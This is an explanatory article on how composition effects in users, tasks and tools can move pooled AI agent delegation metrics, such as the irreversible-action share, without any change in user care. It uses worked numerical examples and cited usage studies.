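# Composition effects in AI agent delegation metrics: separating changes in users and tasks from changes in care

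## What delegation metrics count, and how they can rise when nobody is less careful

An AI agent is a language model that can act as well as produce text. It plans a step, takes it, looks at the result and carries on until it finishes the task or needs to ask something. *Trustworthy agents in practice*, a guide from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, gives the example of an agent asked to submit the receipts from a business trip. The agent transcribes each photo, picks out the amount and the vendor, chooses an expense category and sends the claim through the employer's system. For that last step it needs tools, which are the programs and services it can operate, such as email, a calendar or the expense software. Each use of a tool is a tool call. Companies can log and count tool calls, so in statistics about agents an "action" usually means one tool call, whether the agent has read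 a file or wired money.

Companies that run AI agents use delegation metrics to measure how much their users hand over. These metrics include how long an agent works before it stops and the automatic-approval rate, which is how often users let an agent proceed without approving each step. That rate tends to go up as users gain experience. Another metric is the irreversible-action share, the fraction of all recorded actions that nobody can undo. A pooled share is this fraction computed over all of a company's users and tasks together.

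Outside researchers also produce pooled figures. Stein (2026), in *How are AI agents used?*, sorted 177,436 publicly available agent tools by what they let an agent do: read data, analyse it, or change something in the outside world, such as by editing a file or sending an email. Between November 2024 and February 2026, the tools that change things rose from 27% to 65% of usage, measured by downloads rather than calls. Stein attributes the rise to general-purpose tools that let an agent operate a computer or a web browser. People had begun to install different kinds of tools, but download counts don't measure whether they had also become less careful.

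### What makes an action irreversible

Whether anyone can undo an action depends partly on the setting. *Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) sets three conditions for restoring an earlier state exactly. That state must exist in full somewhere, in a version history or a copy made beforehand. Whoever is acting must already have the right to write it back without another person's help. And no outsider may have seen, received or acted on the changed state. A saved copy makes many edits to a private file recoverable, although restoring it can erase whatever a colleague has added since. An email to a customer fails the third condition, and so does a public message, even if its author deletes it, because the people who read it may still know what it said.

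Counting irreversible actions therefore takes judgement. Waghmare and Sufi graded 536 agent tools on a five-step scale, with help from AI, and put 115 of them (21.5%) in the least recoverable class. Sufi then re-rated a sample, mostly by approving ratings that an AI had proposed. Of the 148 new ratings, only 75 matched the originals, and 67 were stricter. Part of the disagreement came from differing assumptions about whether an outsider might see a change. Two companies with identical logs could publish quite different shares of irreversible actions, and one company could change its own share by rewriting a definition. The 21.5% is a share of listed tools, not a rate of irreversible behaviour, as Waghmare and Sufi point out. A tool that nobody calls counts as much as one that agents call a million times a day.

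### The 0.8% estimate

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) estimates how often agents' actions in real use are irreversible. The company took a random sample of 998,481 tool calls from its public API, which thousands of customers use to build their own products on Claude, and had Claude classify each call from the surrounding instructions and conversation. Of these calls, 0.8% appeared irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. About 80% came from agents with at least one apparent safeguard, and 73% seemed to have a human in the loop in some way. Software engineering made up nearly half of the sample, and no other field made up more than a few percent.

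The 0.8% figure counts calls that appeared irreversible to Claude, which could see the text around a call but not the system it acted on. Some of the actions may have been simulated. Anthropic cannot tell whether the financial trades Claude ordered went through, and it believes that many of the apparent data thefts were evaluations. If the classifier counted simulated actions as irreversible, 0.8% is too high as a measure of lasting consequences. It could also be too low. Privacy constraints kept the researchers from reading the underlying data, and they validated the classifier on internal data where they could. They found that it sometimes detected human involvement where there was none, so the oversight figures are best read as upper bounds. The sample also gives extra weight to long workflows with many calls, and it covers one provider's traffic in late 2025 and early 2026. The 0.8% is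 a usable baseline for that traffic, but not for agents in general.

### Why a rise looks like carelessness

A safeguard is anything that limits or checks what an agent may do. The simplest is a permission setting. In Claude's apps, users can let a type of action always run, make it wait for approval, or block it. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an automatic safeguard, which the company turned on in August 2026 for many users of Claude Code, its programming agent. A classifier checks each tool call in the user's place and tries to block those that are irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's environment.

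Anthropic justified the change partly by citing the share of permission prompts that Claude Code users approve, which is 97%. The company thinks a rate that high suggests that many users approve prompts by reflex. It also grants that most prompts are probably for safe, routine commands, which weakens the inference considerably, because a perfectly careful user would approve 97 of 100 prompts if those 97 were for harmless commands. Anthropic had better evidence from an experiment that showed 1,053 paid testers one clearly dangerous command each among ordinary prompts. Only 143 refused it. The harmlessness of most prompts cannot explain that result, because every tester saw a command they should have refused.

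Suppose a company launches a safeguard and its irreversible-action share climbs over the following months. One obvious explanation is risk compensation, which means taking more risk because a safeguard makes one feel protected. Users may stop reading what they approve and give the agent jobs they would once have kept for themselves. The company has good reason to worry about this, because strong enough risk compensation would cancel the safeguard's benefit entirely.

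Much of the research on risk compensation concerns road safety, where economists call it the offset hypothesis. Winston, Maheshri and Mannering (2006), in *An Exploration of the Offset Hypothesis Using Disaggregate Data*, trace it to work by Lave and Weber in 1970 and to Peltzman's 1975 analysis of car safety regulations. The reasoning is that an airbag makes driving at any given speed less dangerous, so some drivers may drive faster. People do seem to compensate at least a little. Aranguren, Cartaud and colleagues (2023), in *People interact closer when a face mask is worn*, had experimenters ask pedestrians in Paris for directions, with and without a mask. Over more than 4,500 encounters, pedestrians came between 1 and 4 centimetres closer to a masked stranger. Coming closer never cancelled the mask's protection, even when the researchers assumed that a mask only halves the risk of infection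 and draws people much closer than the measured average.

The company is worried about a real mechanism, but other changes can produce the same pattern in pooled data. After American cars acquired driver's side airbags, an insurance index of injury claims rose, which looked like offsetting behaviour. Harless and Hoffer (2003), in *Testing for Offsetting Behavior and Adverse Recruitment Among Drivers of Airbag-Equipped Vehicles*, showed that the rise may instead have come from moral hazard (people acting differently when an insurer pays) and a change in who owned the cars. During the same period, the proportion of new cars in daily rental service more than doubled, and rental drivers are much more likely than other drivers to commit serious driving offences.

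A change in who is driving can also hide risk compensation. Winston and colleagues studied 1,307 drivers in Washington State and found that safety-conscious drivers were more likely to acquire airbags and antilock brakes. Statistics for the whole fleet would then attribute to airbags the safety that came from their owners' caution. In the individual data, neither device had a significant effect on collisions or injuries, and Winston and colleagues infer that drivers traded the added safety for quicker trips. The evidence for this is only suggestive, since they had no record of anyone's speed and their sample held only 32 accidents with even a possible injury. Vertlib, Rosenzweig and colleagues (2023), in *Are car safety systems associated with more speeding violations?*, faced the same problem with Israeli speeding tickets. Car models with driver-assistance systems had more tickets, but once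 the researchers accounted for a general proneness to violations, measured by parking tickets, the association held only among violation-prone drivers.

### The arithmetic of a pooled share

Rental drivers could push up the injury index without any one driver becoming more reckless. The irreversible-action share can move in the same way, and a single line of arithmetic shows how. Put every action into exactly one task category, such as coding or customer messaging. Then:

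pooled share = sum over categories of (category's fraction of all actions × category's irreversible rate)

If *w* is a category's fraction of the actions and *r* is the fraction of its actions that are irreversible, the pooled share is *P* = *w*₁*r*₁ + *w*₂*r*₂ + …, with one term for each category. This holds exactly because a category with *n* of the *N* actions, *x* of them irreversible, adds *x*/*N* to the pooled share, and *x*/*N* = (*n*/*N*)(*x*/*n*) = *wr*. The fractions *w* together make up the task mix.

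In a hypothetical service, 90% of actions are coding, of which 0.5% are irreversible, and 10% are customer messaging, of which 5% are irreversible. The pooled irreversible share is 0.45% + 0.50% = 0.95%. If messaging grows to 20% of actions while both rates stay the same, the pooled share rises to 0.40% + 1.00% = 1.40%. The pooled share would also have risen to 1.40% (0.45% + 0.95%) if the mix had stayed the same and the messaging rate had risen from 5% to 9.5%.

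The change in the mix produces a composition effect, the part of a change in a pooled share that comes from a different mix of users or tasks. The change in the messaging rate produces a rate effect, the part that comes from different rates inside the groups. The two effects call for different responses, but a dashboard that displays only the pooled share doesn't show how much of the change comes from each. A composition effect can occur just because a firm with a large customer-service department has signed up. A rate effect may reflect carelessness, but it can also come from a shift in the mix of tasks within a category as broad as customer messaging.

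When actions shift from one category to another, the pooled share changes by the fraction of all actions that moved times the difference between the two categories' rates, so the mix has no effect if the rates are equal. Here one rate is ten times the other, and moving 10% of all actions to the higher-rate category adds 0.45 percentage points to a share that started below 1%.

The 0.8% estimate could shift in the same way. In an invented example, the software half of Anthropic's sample has an irreversible rate of 0.2% and the other half has a rate of 1.4%, which average 0.8%. If software engineering then fell from 50% to 30% of the traffic, the overall rate would rise to 1.04% with both underlying rates unchanged. Some such shift is likely, since Anthropic expects agents to spread into fields with higher stakes than fixing a bug. A changing population can also lower a delegation metric. The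 longest stretches that Claude Code worked without stopping grew for months, then shortened somewhat after mid-January 2026. Anthropic gives the doubling of users between January and mid-February as one possible reason, but says it cannot separate the effect of a changing user base from other influences.

### The example platform

The following table uses invented figures for a company, the example platform, whose agent does two kinds of work. Coding actions include reading files, editing them and running tests, and few of these are irreversible. Customer-messaging actions include looking up an order, drafting a reply and sending it. Only some of these reach a customer, so the irreversible rate in this category is around 5%.

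The company launches a safeguard between two periods of equal length. Existing users are present in both periods. Entrants, here a single new enterprise customer, are present only in the later one. The platform has no leavers (users present only in the earlier period).

| Period | Users | Task category | Actions | Irreversible rate | Irreversible actions |
|---|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Before launch | Existing users | Coding | 900,000 | 0.5% | 4,500 |
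| Before launch | Existing users | Customer messaging | 100,000 | 5% | 5,000 |
| **Before launch** | **All** | **All** | **1,000,000** | **0.95%** | **9,500** |
| After launch | Existing users | Coding | 850,000 | 0.4% | 3,400 |
| After launch | Existing users | Customer messaging | 150,000 | 4% | 6,000 |
| After launch | Entrant | Coding | 400,000 | 0.4% | 1,600 |
| After launch | Entrant | Customer messaging | 600,000 | 4% | 24,000 |
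| **After launch** | **All** | **All** | **2,000,000** | **1.75%** | **35,000** |

The pooled share rises from 0.95% to 1.75%, an increase of 84%. During the same months, a new customer joined the platform and accounts for half of all actions on it. A manager who sees only the two percentages and the launch date could easily conclude that the safeguard has made people careless.

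## Establish how the users, tasks and tools have changed

Before asking whether users have become less careful, an analyst needs to know which users, tasks and tools were added, dropped out or grew between the two dates. This requires counts of users and actions by customer, product, task category and connected tool, along with the dates of anything that could have changed those counts. The analyst can examine the rates of irreversible actions later.

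For the example platform, the inventory fits in a small table.

| Users | Actions before launch | Actions after launch | Messaging as a share of actions, before | Messaging as a share of actions, after |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Existing users | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 | 10% | 15% |
| Entrant | 0 | 1,000,000 | – | 60% |
| **All** | **1,000,000** | **2,000,000** | **10%** | **37.5%** |

The company will probably notice the new customer. The change among existing users is easier to miss because their total stayed at exactly one million actions while 50,000 moved from coding to customer messaging. The table doesn't show why they moved. The platform might have launched an email connector, or the existing users might have had a busy sales season. Published data on AI use include cases of both kinds of change and several others.

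### New users and products

*Learning curves* (Anthropic, 2026) compares conversations on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chatbot, in November 2025 and February 2026. The ten most common tasks fell from 24% of conversations to 19%. Personal use rose from 35% to 42%, and coursework fell from 19% to 12%. Anthropic offers several explanations: sign-ups increased from around February and brought in more casual users, students in some countries were on winter break, and programmers were moving their work to the company's API, where Claude Code now produces much of the traffic.

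Shares have to add up to 100%, so one can rise just because another falls. Suppose that students had stayed away and everyone else had carried on as before. Of every 100 conversations in November, 19 were coursework. For coursework to fall to 12% while the other 81 conversations stayed the same, the total would have to shrink to about 92, and the 35 personal conversations would then make up 38% of it. So the winter break could account for three of the seven points by which personal use rose, without any additional personal conversations.

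New users could account for much of the rest, but only if many had joined. In February, 44% of the newest users' conversations were about personal matters, compared with 38% for people who had signed up a year earlier. If all existing users had been like those who signed up a year earlier, doubling the user base with new users would have raised the personal share by three percentage points.

Programmers who moved from Claude.ai to the API still use Claude. Since August 2025, the share of computer and mathematical tasks has fallen by 18% on Claude.ai and risen by 14% in the API. Someone who looked only at Claude.ai might conclude that programmers were losing interest in Claude. The move also affects task counts, because Claude Code splits a programming job into many small API calls, which Anthropic's system labels as separate tasks.

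When work moves from one product to another, the share of irreversible actions on the original product can rise without any change in how people behave. If half of the example platform's pre-launch coding work had moved to a separate app with its own dashboard, 550,000 actions would have remained on the original dashboard. Of these, 7,250 would have been irreversible (2,250 in coding and 5,000 in messaging), raising the share on that dashboard from 0.95% to 1.32%.

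*The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) describes the much faster expansion of Codex, OpenAI's agent for programming and other office work. Its number of weekly users grew more than fivefold between January 1 and June 1, 2026, with faster growth among non-developers than among developers. Over the longer period shown in the paper's growth chart, OpenAI also launched Codex apps for Mac and Windows, opened Codex to people on free and cheap plans, and updated the app for knowledge work.

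Johnston and colleagues classified people as developers or non-developers by what they had mostly asked Codex to do in the 30 days before June 11, 2026. This method is better for describing current users than for tracing how the user base changed. A programmer who had recently switched to writing reports would count as a non-developer in every earlier month too. Anyone who had stopped using Codex by mid-May had no recent requests to classify. If the growth chart leaves those people out, it understates how many users Codex had at the start and so overstates the growth.

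Adoption also varied widely by job. In outside organisations with good data on job titles, the average engineer produced 26.8% of their output with Codex rather than ChatGPT, about five times the share at the start of the year. For the average member of a legal team, the figure was 1.9%. Johnston and colleagues measure output in tokens, the small pieces of text that a model reads and writes. When they instead pooled all the tokens in each profession, Codex accounted for 88.3% of the engineers' output and 17.6% of the lawyers'. Most people in these organisations had not used Codex, and those who had were producing far more than their colleagues. An inventory should therefore list the heaviest users individually, since a few of them can determine a pooled figure.

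Johnston and colleagues had a model estimate how long each request would take an experienced person without AI. The share of individual users who sent at least one request estimated to take more than eight hours rose from 2.1% in December 2025 to 25.6% in May 2026. That looks like a big change in how much people are willing to delegate, and Johnston and colleagues link it to better models and to users' growing experience.

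However, their main analysis counts whoever was active in each period, without separating existing users from entrants. After fivefold growth, at least four in five of the people using Codex in a week in June had not used it in the first week of January. If individual accounts grew at the same rate, the share of existing users sending an eight-hour request could have stayed at 2.1%, provided that about 31% of entrants sent one. It seems more likely that both groups changed, since the models improved for everyone, but the published percentages are consistent with either explanation.

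This measure counts users who sent at least one long request, so it also rises when people send more requests overall. If one request in 500 is an eight-hour task, a user who sends 10 requests a month has a 2% chance of sending at least one, and a user who sends 100 has an 18% chance. Part of the rise could therefore come from people using Codex more often for the same kinds of work. The share of all requests that were long would show how large that part is.

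### New kinds of work

People can also start using the same product for different work. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) used a classifier to assign each of about 400,000 interactive Claude Code sessions to the one activity that best described it. The mix of activities changed substantially between October 2025 and April 2026.

| Kind of work | Share of sessions, October 2025 | Share of sessions, April 2026 |
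|---|---:|---:|
| Fixing broken code | 33% | 19% |
| Operating software | 14% | 21% |
| Writing and data analysis | about 10% | about 20% |

Operating software includes deploying programs, changing their configuration and monitoring systems while they run. A deployment can affect customers immediately, whereas a bug fix in a programmer's private copy normally affects nobody until someone releases it. A shift from fixing software to operating it would therefore probably raise the share of actions that are irreversible. Anthropic didn't measure irreversibility by kind of work, so the size of that effect is unknown.

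The classification seems reasonably sound for code. Automatic records confirmed that code had changed in more than 90% of the sessions the classifier labelled as creating or modifying it. It's harder to tell why the mix changed. The sessions came from about 235,000 people, an average of 1.7 each, so most of the people in the April sample were probably not in the October one. Users' occupations shifted too, with management, sales and law growing fastest outside software.

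Better models could also have reduced the need for repairs. In *The Anthropic Economic Index report*, Appel, McCrory and colleagues (2025) had already seen a similar change on Claude.ai by August 2025. Writing new code had grown from 4.1% to 8.6% of use and debugging had shrunk from 16.1% to 13.3%, which they thought might mean that models were making fewer mistakes. The repairs may also have moved out of the Claude Code data, which cover only sessions in which a person takes part. If a team sets up a script that has Claude repair failing tests overnight, those repairs drop out of the sample although Claude is still doing them.

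So the table could reflect new users, new habits among existing users, more reliable models or a gap in coverage. The average session also became more valuable over the same months, which is compatible with all four explanations.

### New integrations

An integration gives an agent access to a tool it couldn't use before. When a company knows the launch date, the integration's effect on tasks is sometimes easy to recognise. Anthropic gave Claude web search in March 2025, and Appel and colleagues found that searching electronic sources had grown from 0.03% of Claude.ai use to 0.49% by August. Internet-based research grew from 0.003% to 0.27% after a research feature launched in April. No experiment tested whether the features caused this growth, but the tasks that grew were the ones the features perform, and they had been close to zero beforehand.

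The share of developing instructional materials grew by more than either of the other two, from 0.2% to 1.5%. Appel and colleagues think it grew because more teachers had started using Claude. The three increases look alike in a list of task shares, so an analyst needs a launch calendar and some knowledge of the users to distinguish an integration from a new group of customers.

Stein's study of agent tools covers integrations across many companies. It draws on servers that follow the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting agents to outside services. An MCP server is a small program that offers an agent one or more tools, such as one for reading a calendar and another for adding appointments.

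Stein's full paper and Stein's abstract on the UK AI Security Institute's website both give the 27% mentioned earlier as the starting share of usage that went to action tools, the ones that change something. A chart caption in Stein's blog summary gives 24%. All three give 65% as the final share. The blog post and the paper also differ slightly on other numbers, such as how many servers could make payments in January 2025 (46 in the blog post, 47 in the paper). The blog post is probably based on an earlier run of the data, although Stein doesn't explain the gap in either text. The 27% is the better figure to use because the paper gives a full account of the method, but the choice makes little difference to a rise of around 40 points.

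A more serious question is what the 65% measures. Stein relies on downloads rather than calls, and counts each installation of a server as one use of every tool on it. If a server has one tool for reading files and three for changing them, each installation adds one use to the reading tools and three to the action tools, even if the agent only reads files. A developer who adds more action tools to a popular server can therefore raise the share even if no agent does anything new.

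Installations and calls can also diverge over time. An agent in routine use may install a server once and call it for months, while a programmer who keeps setting up new virtual machines reinstalls it each time. Download counts leave out copies already stored on a computer, remote servers, and the ready-made connectors in chatbots. Stein could match only 3,854 of 19,388 servers to download records, and warns that the data may mostly reflect which tools developers are trying out.

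The user base at the end was also almost entirely new. Monthly downloads grew 175-fold, from about 80,000 in January 2025 to 14 million in February 2026, so the people who installed tools early have almost no weight in the final percentage. That percentage would be almost the same if none of them had changed tools.

Figures for actual calls are scarcer. The Agentic AI Foundation's *MCP Usage Surged as the Protocol Went Stateless* (2026) reports that MCP calls from ChatGPT users reached 98 times their January level by August 2026, and more than doubled in August alone. OpenAI was making connected tools easier to find at the time. The foundation, the industry body that hosts MCP, also notes that one request often leads to several calls. For example, an agent helping someone prepare for a meeting may check a calendar, search Slack and email, and open Google Drive documents.

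The calls in that example only read information. If that is typical, new integrations can lower the share of actions that are irreversible. Suppose the example platform had connected its agent to a document store before the launch, adding 500,000 read-only calls. The same 9,500 irreversible actions would have been spread over 1,500,000 actions, and the share would have fallen from 0.95% to 0.63%. Other integrations can raise it. Resend, a service that companies use to send email, saw its monthly MCP calls double between July and August, and some of those calls presumably sent messages that nobody could take back.

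### Uses that spread suddenly

Sometimes one application grows so fast that it changes the totals for a whole service. OpenClaw is an open-source framework for running AI agents. Its creator saved its first code to a public GitHub repository on November 25, 2025, and by mid-February it had 196,000 stars, a rough measure of popularity. The software writer Willison (2026) found it remarkable that an open-source project could attract so much hype so quickly.

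OpenClaw's effect is visible on OpenRouter, a service that gives applications access to models from many companies. OpenRouter's *App & Agent Rankings* rank OpenClaw first among the public applications that have opted into usage tracking, with 13.7 trillion tokens, followed by the programming agent Kilo Code with 4.98 trillion. China Innovation Watch's *OpenClaw's China frenzy* (2026) reports that Chinese models processed 61% of OpenRouter's tokens in late February because of demand from OpenClaw.

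OpenClaw is large enough to have had such an effect, but other applications may also have switched to Chinese models in the same weeks. OpenRouter could check by calculating Chinese models' share with and without OpenClaw's traffic, both before and after the framework became popular. If the share rose just as much without OpenClaw, the newsletter's explanation would be wrong.

A company that runs agents can do the same with its delegation metrics, as long as its logs record which application each action came from. Token counts are a poor substitute. An agent can use many tokens to read a long document and few to send an email, so the application with the most tokens may not have the most irreversible actions.

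### The calendar and abuse

Some changes in the mix of tasks reverse by themselves. For a later Economic Index report, Anthropic sampled conversations continuously rather than for one week at a time, which made daily patterns visible. Personal use was around 35% of conversations on weekdays and just under 50% at weekends. In Claude Code, work on back-end systems and data storage fell most at weekends, while gaming and quantitative trading were among the uses that grew most.

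Comparing calendar months can make this pattern look like a trend. A 30-day month contains between eight and ten weekend days. If personal use is 35% on weekdays and 50% at weekends, and every day has the same traffic, the monthly share is 39% with eight weekend days and 40% with ten. A one-point difference is small next to the changes described above, but it would be large for a metric like the irreversible-action share, which starts below 1%. Comparing periods of whole weeks avoids the problem.

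Deadlines are harder to average out. On April 14, 2026, the day before the US tax filing deadline, conversations about tax were eight times as common as on an average day in May. They stayed at about that level on April 15 and dropped sharply the next day. Anthropic counted conversations and doesn't say how many people had Claude submit anything. But if a company's agent files tax returns, its irreversible actions would fall steeply from April to May for reasons unrelated to caution. It would be better to compare April with the previous April, if the company was in business then.

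Abuse can distort a delegation metric too. In the August 2025 data, Utah's use of Claude was 3.78 times what would be expected from its working-age population, the second-highest figure in the United States after Washington, DC. Appel and colleagues suspected that some of this traffic came from coordinated abuse. Utah also had an unusually high "directive" score, the share of conversations in which a user hands over a whole task and Claude completes it with little back-and-forth. Someone running scripts through many accounts has no reason to discuss the work with Claude, so the conversations look like those of very trusting users.

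Banning such accounts creates a second distortion. They become leavers, so the directive score drops and the remaining users appear to have started supervising more closely. It's safer to keep suspicious accounts in the records, mark them, and calculate the metric with and without them.

### Several changes at once

A pooled figure is hard to interpret when many things change together, as Claude Code's turn durations show. A turn lasts from when Claude starts working until it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted by the user. In its study of agent autonomy, Anthropic found that the median turn lasted about 45 seconds and stayed between 40 and 55 seconds for months. The 99.9th percentile, which one turn in a thousand exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes in late September 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January 2026, before the decline mentioned earlier.

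Anthropic considers a stable median normal for a fast-growing product, because inexperienced newcomers give the agent less latitude, which offsets the longer turns of established users. But the median would also be stable if most people had never changed how they work with the agent. Separate medians for newcomers and established users would distinguish between these explanations.

Anthropic reasonably argues that more capable models do not fully explain the rise in the longest turns, because their duration grew smoothly instead of jumping with each release. It suggests that experienced users came to trust the tool, tried more ambitious tasks and benefited from improvements to the product. Turn duration is an imperfect measure of any of these, since a faster model or splitting the work among agents running in parallel shortens a turn even if the user delegates just as much.

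The doubling of the user base could have contributed to the decline even if established users changed nothing. Suppose the newcomers produced as many turns as the established users, but no very long ones. The longest 0.1% of all turns would then all come from established users and make up the longest 0.2% of their turns. The new 99.9th percentile would therefore equal the established users' 99.8th percentile, which is shorter than their 99.9th.

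Anthropic also suggests that people returned from the holidays and replaced hobby projects with more tightly defined work, and it thinks a combination of causes is most likely. The newsletter Latent Space reads the same chart as a dip when the number of users jumped, then a recovery when Anthropic released its Opus 4.6 model. If both are right, new users, a new model and the end of the holidays all affected the figure within about two months.

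### Records to keep

Separating these causes afterwards requires the right records, which even the company that runs the service may not have. On its public API, Anthropic can't directly measure how long a user has been active or reliably group separate requests into sessions. People who use its customers' products don't sign up with Anthropic.

Changes in measurement also belong in the records. When Appel and colleagues used a newer Claude model to classify the conversations from August 2025, 49% counted as automation, meaning that the user mainly wanted a task done. With the model they had used for the previous report, 45% of the same conversations did. They could make this comparison only because they still had access to the older model.

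The following records cover the changes described in this section and are much easier to collect from the start than to reconstruct after a metric has changed.

| Record | What an analyst can do with it |
|---|---|
| Sign-up date, and dates of first and last activity | Separate existing users, entrants and leavers |
| Customer and user identifiers that stay the same across products | Find large new customers, and follow people who switch products |
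| Product surface (chatbot, programming tool, API) and whether a person took part | Notice when work moves out of the data |
| Application that sent the request | Recalculate a metric without one suddenly popular use |
| Task category, with the version of the classifier that assigned it | Distinguish a new mix of tasks from a new way of labelling them |
| Connected tools, with the date each user connected them | Compare the mix before and after an integration |
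| Every tool call, and whether it read or changed something | Avoid relying on installations or tokens |
| Launch dates of models, features, default settings and pricing plans | Check whether a change began when something launched |
| Date and local time of each action, with holidays and deadlines | Compare whole weeks and matching seasons |
| Marks for suspected abuse and for test traffic, with the dates of any bans | Calculate the metric with and without these accounts |

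## Choose the unit, the denominator and the task categories

An irreversible-action share is one count divided by another, and the same logs give very different shares depending on what the analyst counts. In an invented example, Ana's agent took 1,000 actions last month over 20 coding sessions, and one was irreversible. Ben's agent took 10 actions over two sessions, including one irreversible action in each, an email to a customer.

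| What the analyst counts | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---:|
| Actions that are irreversible | 3 of 1,010 | 0.3% |
| Sessions with an irreversible action | 3 of 22 | 13.6% |
| Average of the users' own shares | (0.1% + 20%) / 2 | 10% |
| Users with an irreversible action | 2 of 2 | 100% |

The average share across customers is 0.3% if Ana and Ben work for the same customer and 10% if they work for different customers.

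The share per action is the right measure for estimating how much lasting damage agents could do, ideally reported with the number of irreversible actions. But Ana accounts for 99% of the actions, so this share barely reflects Ben's behavior. An average over users is better for studying how people behave because it gives each person the same weight, but it is noisy when users have few actions. Ben's 20% is based on ten actions, and it would have been 10% if one of his emails had stayed a draft.

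An exact formula links the two figures. If each user has *n* actions and an irreversible rate *r*, then:

pooled share − average of users' shares = covariance of *n* and *r* ÷ average *n*

The covariance is negative here because the most active users have the lowest rates, and this makes the pooled share 9.75 percentage points lower than the average over users. The pooled share can therefore change when only users' activity changes. If Ana did twice as much coding at the same rate, the pooled share would fall from 0.30% to 0.20%, while the average over users would stay at 10%.

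The unit also determines how much one large customer affects the result. On the example platform, the entrant's share is 2.56% and the existing users' share after the launch is 0.94%. If the existing users belonged to 99 customers, all with the same share, the average over all 100 customers would rise from 0.95% before the launch to 0.96% after it, while the pooled share rises by 84%.

Published metrics often mix units. Anthropic's autonomy study measured automatic approval by session and interruptions by turn. People with fewer than 50 Claude Code sessions used full auto-approval in about 20% of them, and people with 750 used it in over 40%. New users interrupted 5% of turns, and experienced users interrupted around 9%. If interruptions were independent, 40% of ten-turn sessions would have at least one interruption among new users, and 61% would among experienced users.

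Anthropic also found that interventions by its own staff fell from 5.4 per session in August 2025 to 3.3 in December. This finding covers different people and uses a different unit from the rise in interruptions, so the two need not conflict. Someone who always interrupts one turn in ten will do so five times in a 50-turn session and three times in a 30-turn session.

### Long jobs and growing denominators

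Anthropic sampled individual tool calls from its API, so jobs that took more calls were more likely to appear in the sample. A programming agent may read and edit the same files dozens of times, while an agent that answers an email needs only a few calls.

Suppose a dataset contains 50 coding jobs of 100 calls each, with no irreversible calls, and 50 email jobs of five calls each, where the last call sends the message and is irreversible. Coding makes up half of the jobs but 95% of the calls. Only 0.95% of the calls are irreversible, although half of the jobs include one. An analyst who wants each job to count equally can weight each call by one divided by the number of calls in its job. This requires session identifiers, which a company usually has for its own agent but which Anthropic lacks for its customers' agents.

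The choice of sampling unit doesn't always matter this much. Appel and colleagues sampled conversations rather than users, and note that the two methods gave similar results in earlier work. But the number of conversations per user probably varies less than the number of tool calls per job, so that finding doesn't justify sampling by tool call.

The choice of unit can also distort comparisons between products. In November 2025, 64% of API records were directive, compared with 32% of Claude.ai conversations. But an API record is a single prompt and response, sometimes from the middle of a longer exchange, so it cannot contain much back-and-forth. Anthropic acknowledges that this explains part of the difference.

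Even with one product and one unit, extra read-only calls can lower the irreversible share of all actions, as in the earlier document store example. A new model that looks up more information before sending each email would have the same effect. Irreversible actions per completed job and the irreversible share of actions that change something would both stay the same.

Prompts are a poor unit for counting jobs because the number of prompts per job varies between products. In the June edition of its Economic Index, Anthropic (2026) found that the median conversation that produced a blog post or article took 13 rounds in its chat app and Cowork, its agent for office work. The median Claude Code session that produced one had a single human prompt. A metric that counts each prompt as a delegation would therefore show 13 times as much delegation for an article written in the chat app or Cowork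 as for the same article written in Claude Code.

Metrics based on time raise a similar problem. SyFI TraceLab, a University of Washington project that analyses logs from coding agents, measured how long agents waited for a person to reply. In Claude's logs, 79.6% of waits ended within five minutes, but short waits made up almost none of the total waiting time. From the same data, a company could accurately report either that its users usually reply quickly or that its agents spend most of their waiting time on slow replies.

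### Exposure and care

The irreversible-action share measures exposure, which is how often agents do things that nobody can undo. It doesn't measure what people do to prevent the wrong irreversible actions, so a higher share doesn't by itself mean that people are less careful.

Care needs its own measure, such as the fraction of irreversible actions that a person reviewed first. If users of the example platform had reviewed 80% of irreversible actions in both periods, they would have been equally careful by this measure, but the number of unreviewed irreversible actions would have risen from 1,900 to 7,000. The company should worry about that increase even if no user has become careless.

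Companies have to record the review of irreversible actions separately, because an overall figure for human involvement doesn't show whether those actions were reviewed. Anthropic estimates that, in the same sample, 73% of tool calls had a human in the loop and 0.8% were irreversible. From these figures alone, the 27% of calls with no apparent human involvement could include every irreversible action or none of them.

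A change in the mix of tasks can also change a measure of care. Anthropic detected human involvement in 87% of tool calls on the simplest tasks and 67% on highly complex ones. At those rates, if a company's calls were split evenly between the two kinds of task and the complex share then rose to 70%, its overall figure would fall from 77% to 73%, even though supervision of each kind had not changed. The reviewed fraction therefore needs to be broken down by task category too.

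What counts as a review also matters. A click on "approve" is weak evidence that someone checked the action, since many of Anthropic's paid testers approved a dangerous command. The time someone spent on the approval prompt, or whether they opened the draft, is better evidence. The log should also record whether the user or the model initiated the review. When Claude Code stops on its own, it does so to get approval or confirmation 11% of the time. If a new model asks more often, the reviewed fraction will rise even if users are no more careful.

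Experienced users approve actions automatically more often, but they also interrupt the agent more often. Anthropic suggests that they have replaced step-by-step approval with active monitoring. Monitoring can work well for file edits, which a user can reverse. It is a weaker defence against irreversible actions such as sending an email, because interrupting the agent afterwards doesn't undo them.

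People also have limited time to review. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026) estimate in *How employment is changing at Anthropic* that even non-technical staff at the company would need half their work week to read everything their agents produce. In a 40-hour week that is 20 hours, so an employee who spends 10 hours reading covers half of the output. If the output doubles, the same 10 hours cover only a quarter. An analyst should therefore report the hours spent on review along with the fraction reviewed. Some of Anthropic's employees have responded to this limit by building tools to monitor their agents, which a count of individually reviewed actions would miss.

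### Categories based on the request

To separate a change in the task mix from a change in behaviour, an analyst has to sort actions into task categories. The categories should reflect what the user asked for, not what the agent did. Suppose one category held all sent messages and payments and the other held everything else. The share of irreversible actions would be 100% in the first and 0% in the second by definition, and the pooled share would equal the first category's fraction of all actions. If users stopped reading drafts and let the agent send everything, the analyst would see a new mix with constant rates, and a loss of care would look like a composition effect.

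A category such as "reply to a customer's complaint" avoids this problem because it includes both drafts that wait for a person and replies that the agent sends itself. The analyst can take the label from the user's first message and apply it to every action that follows. The analyst still needs to check whether the safeguard led people to make different requests.

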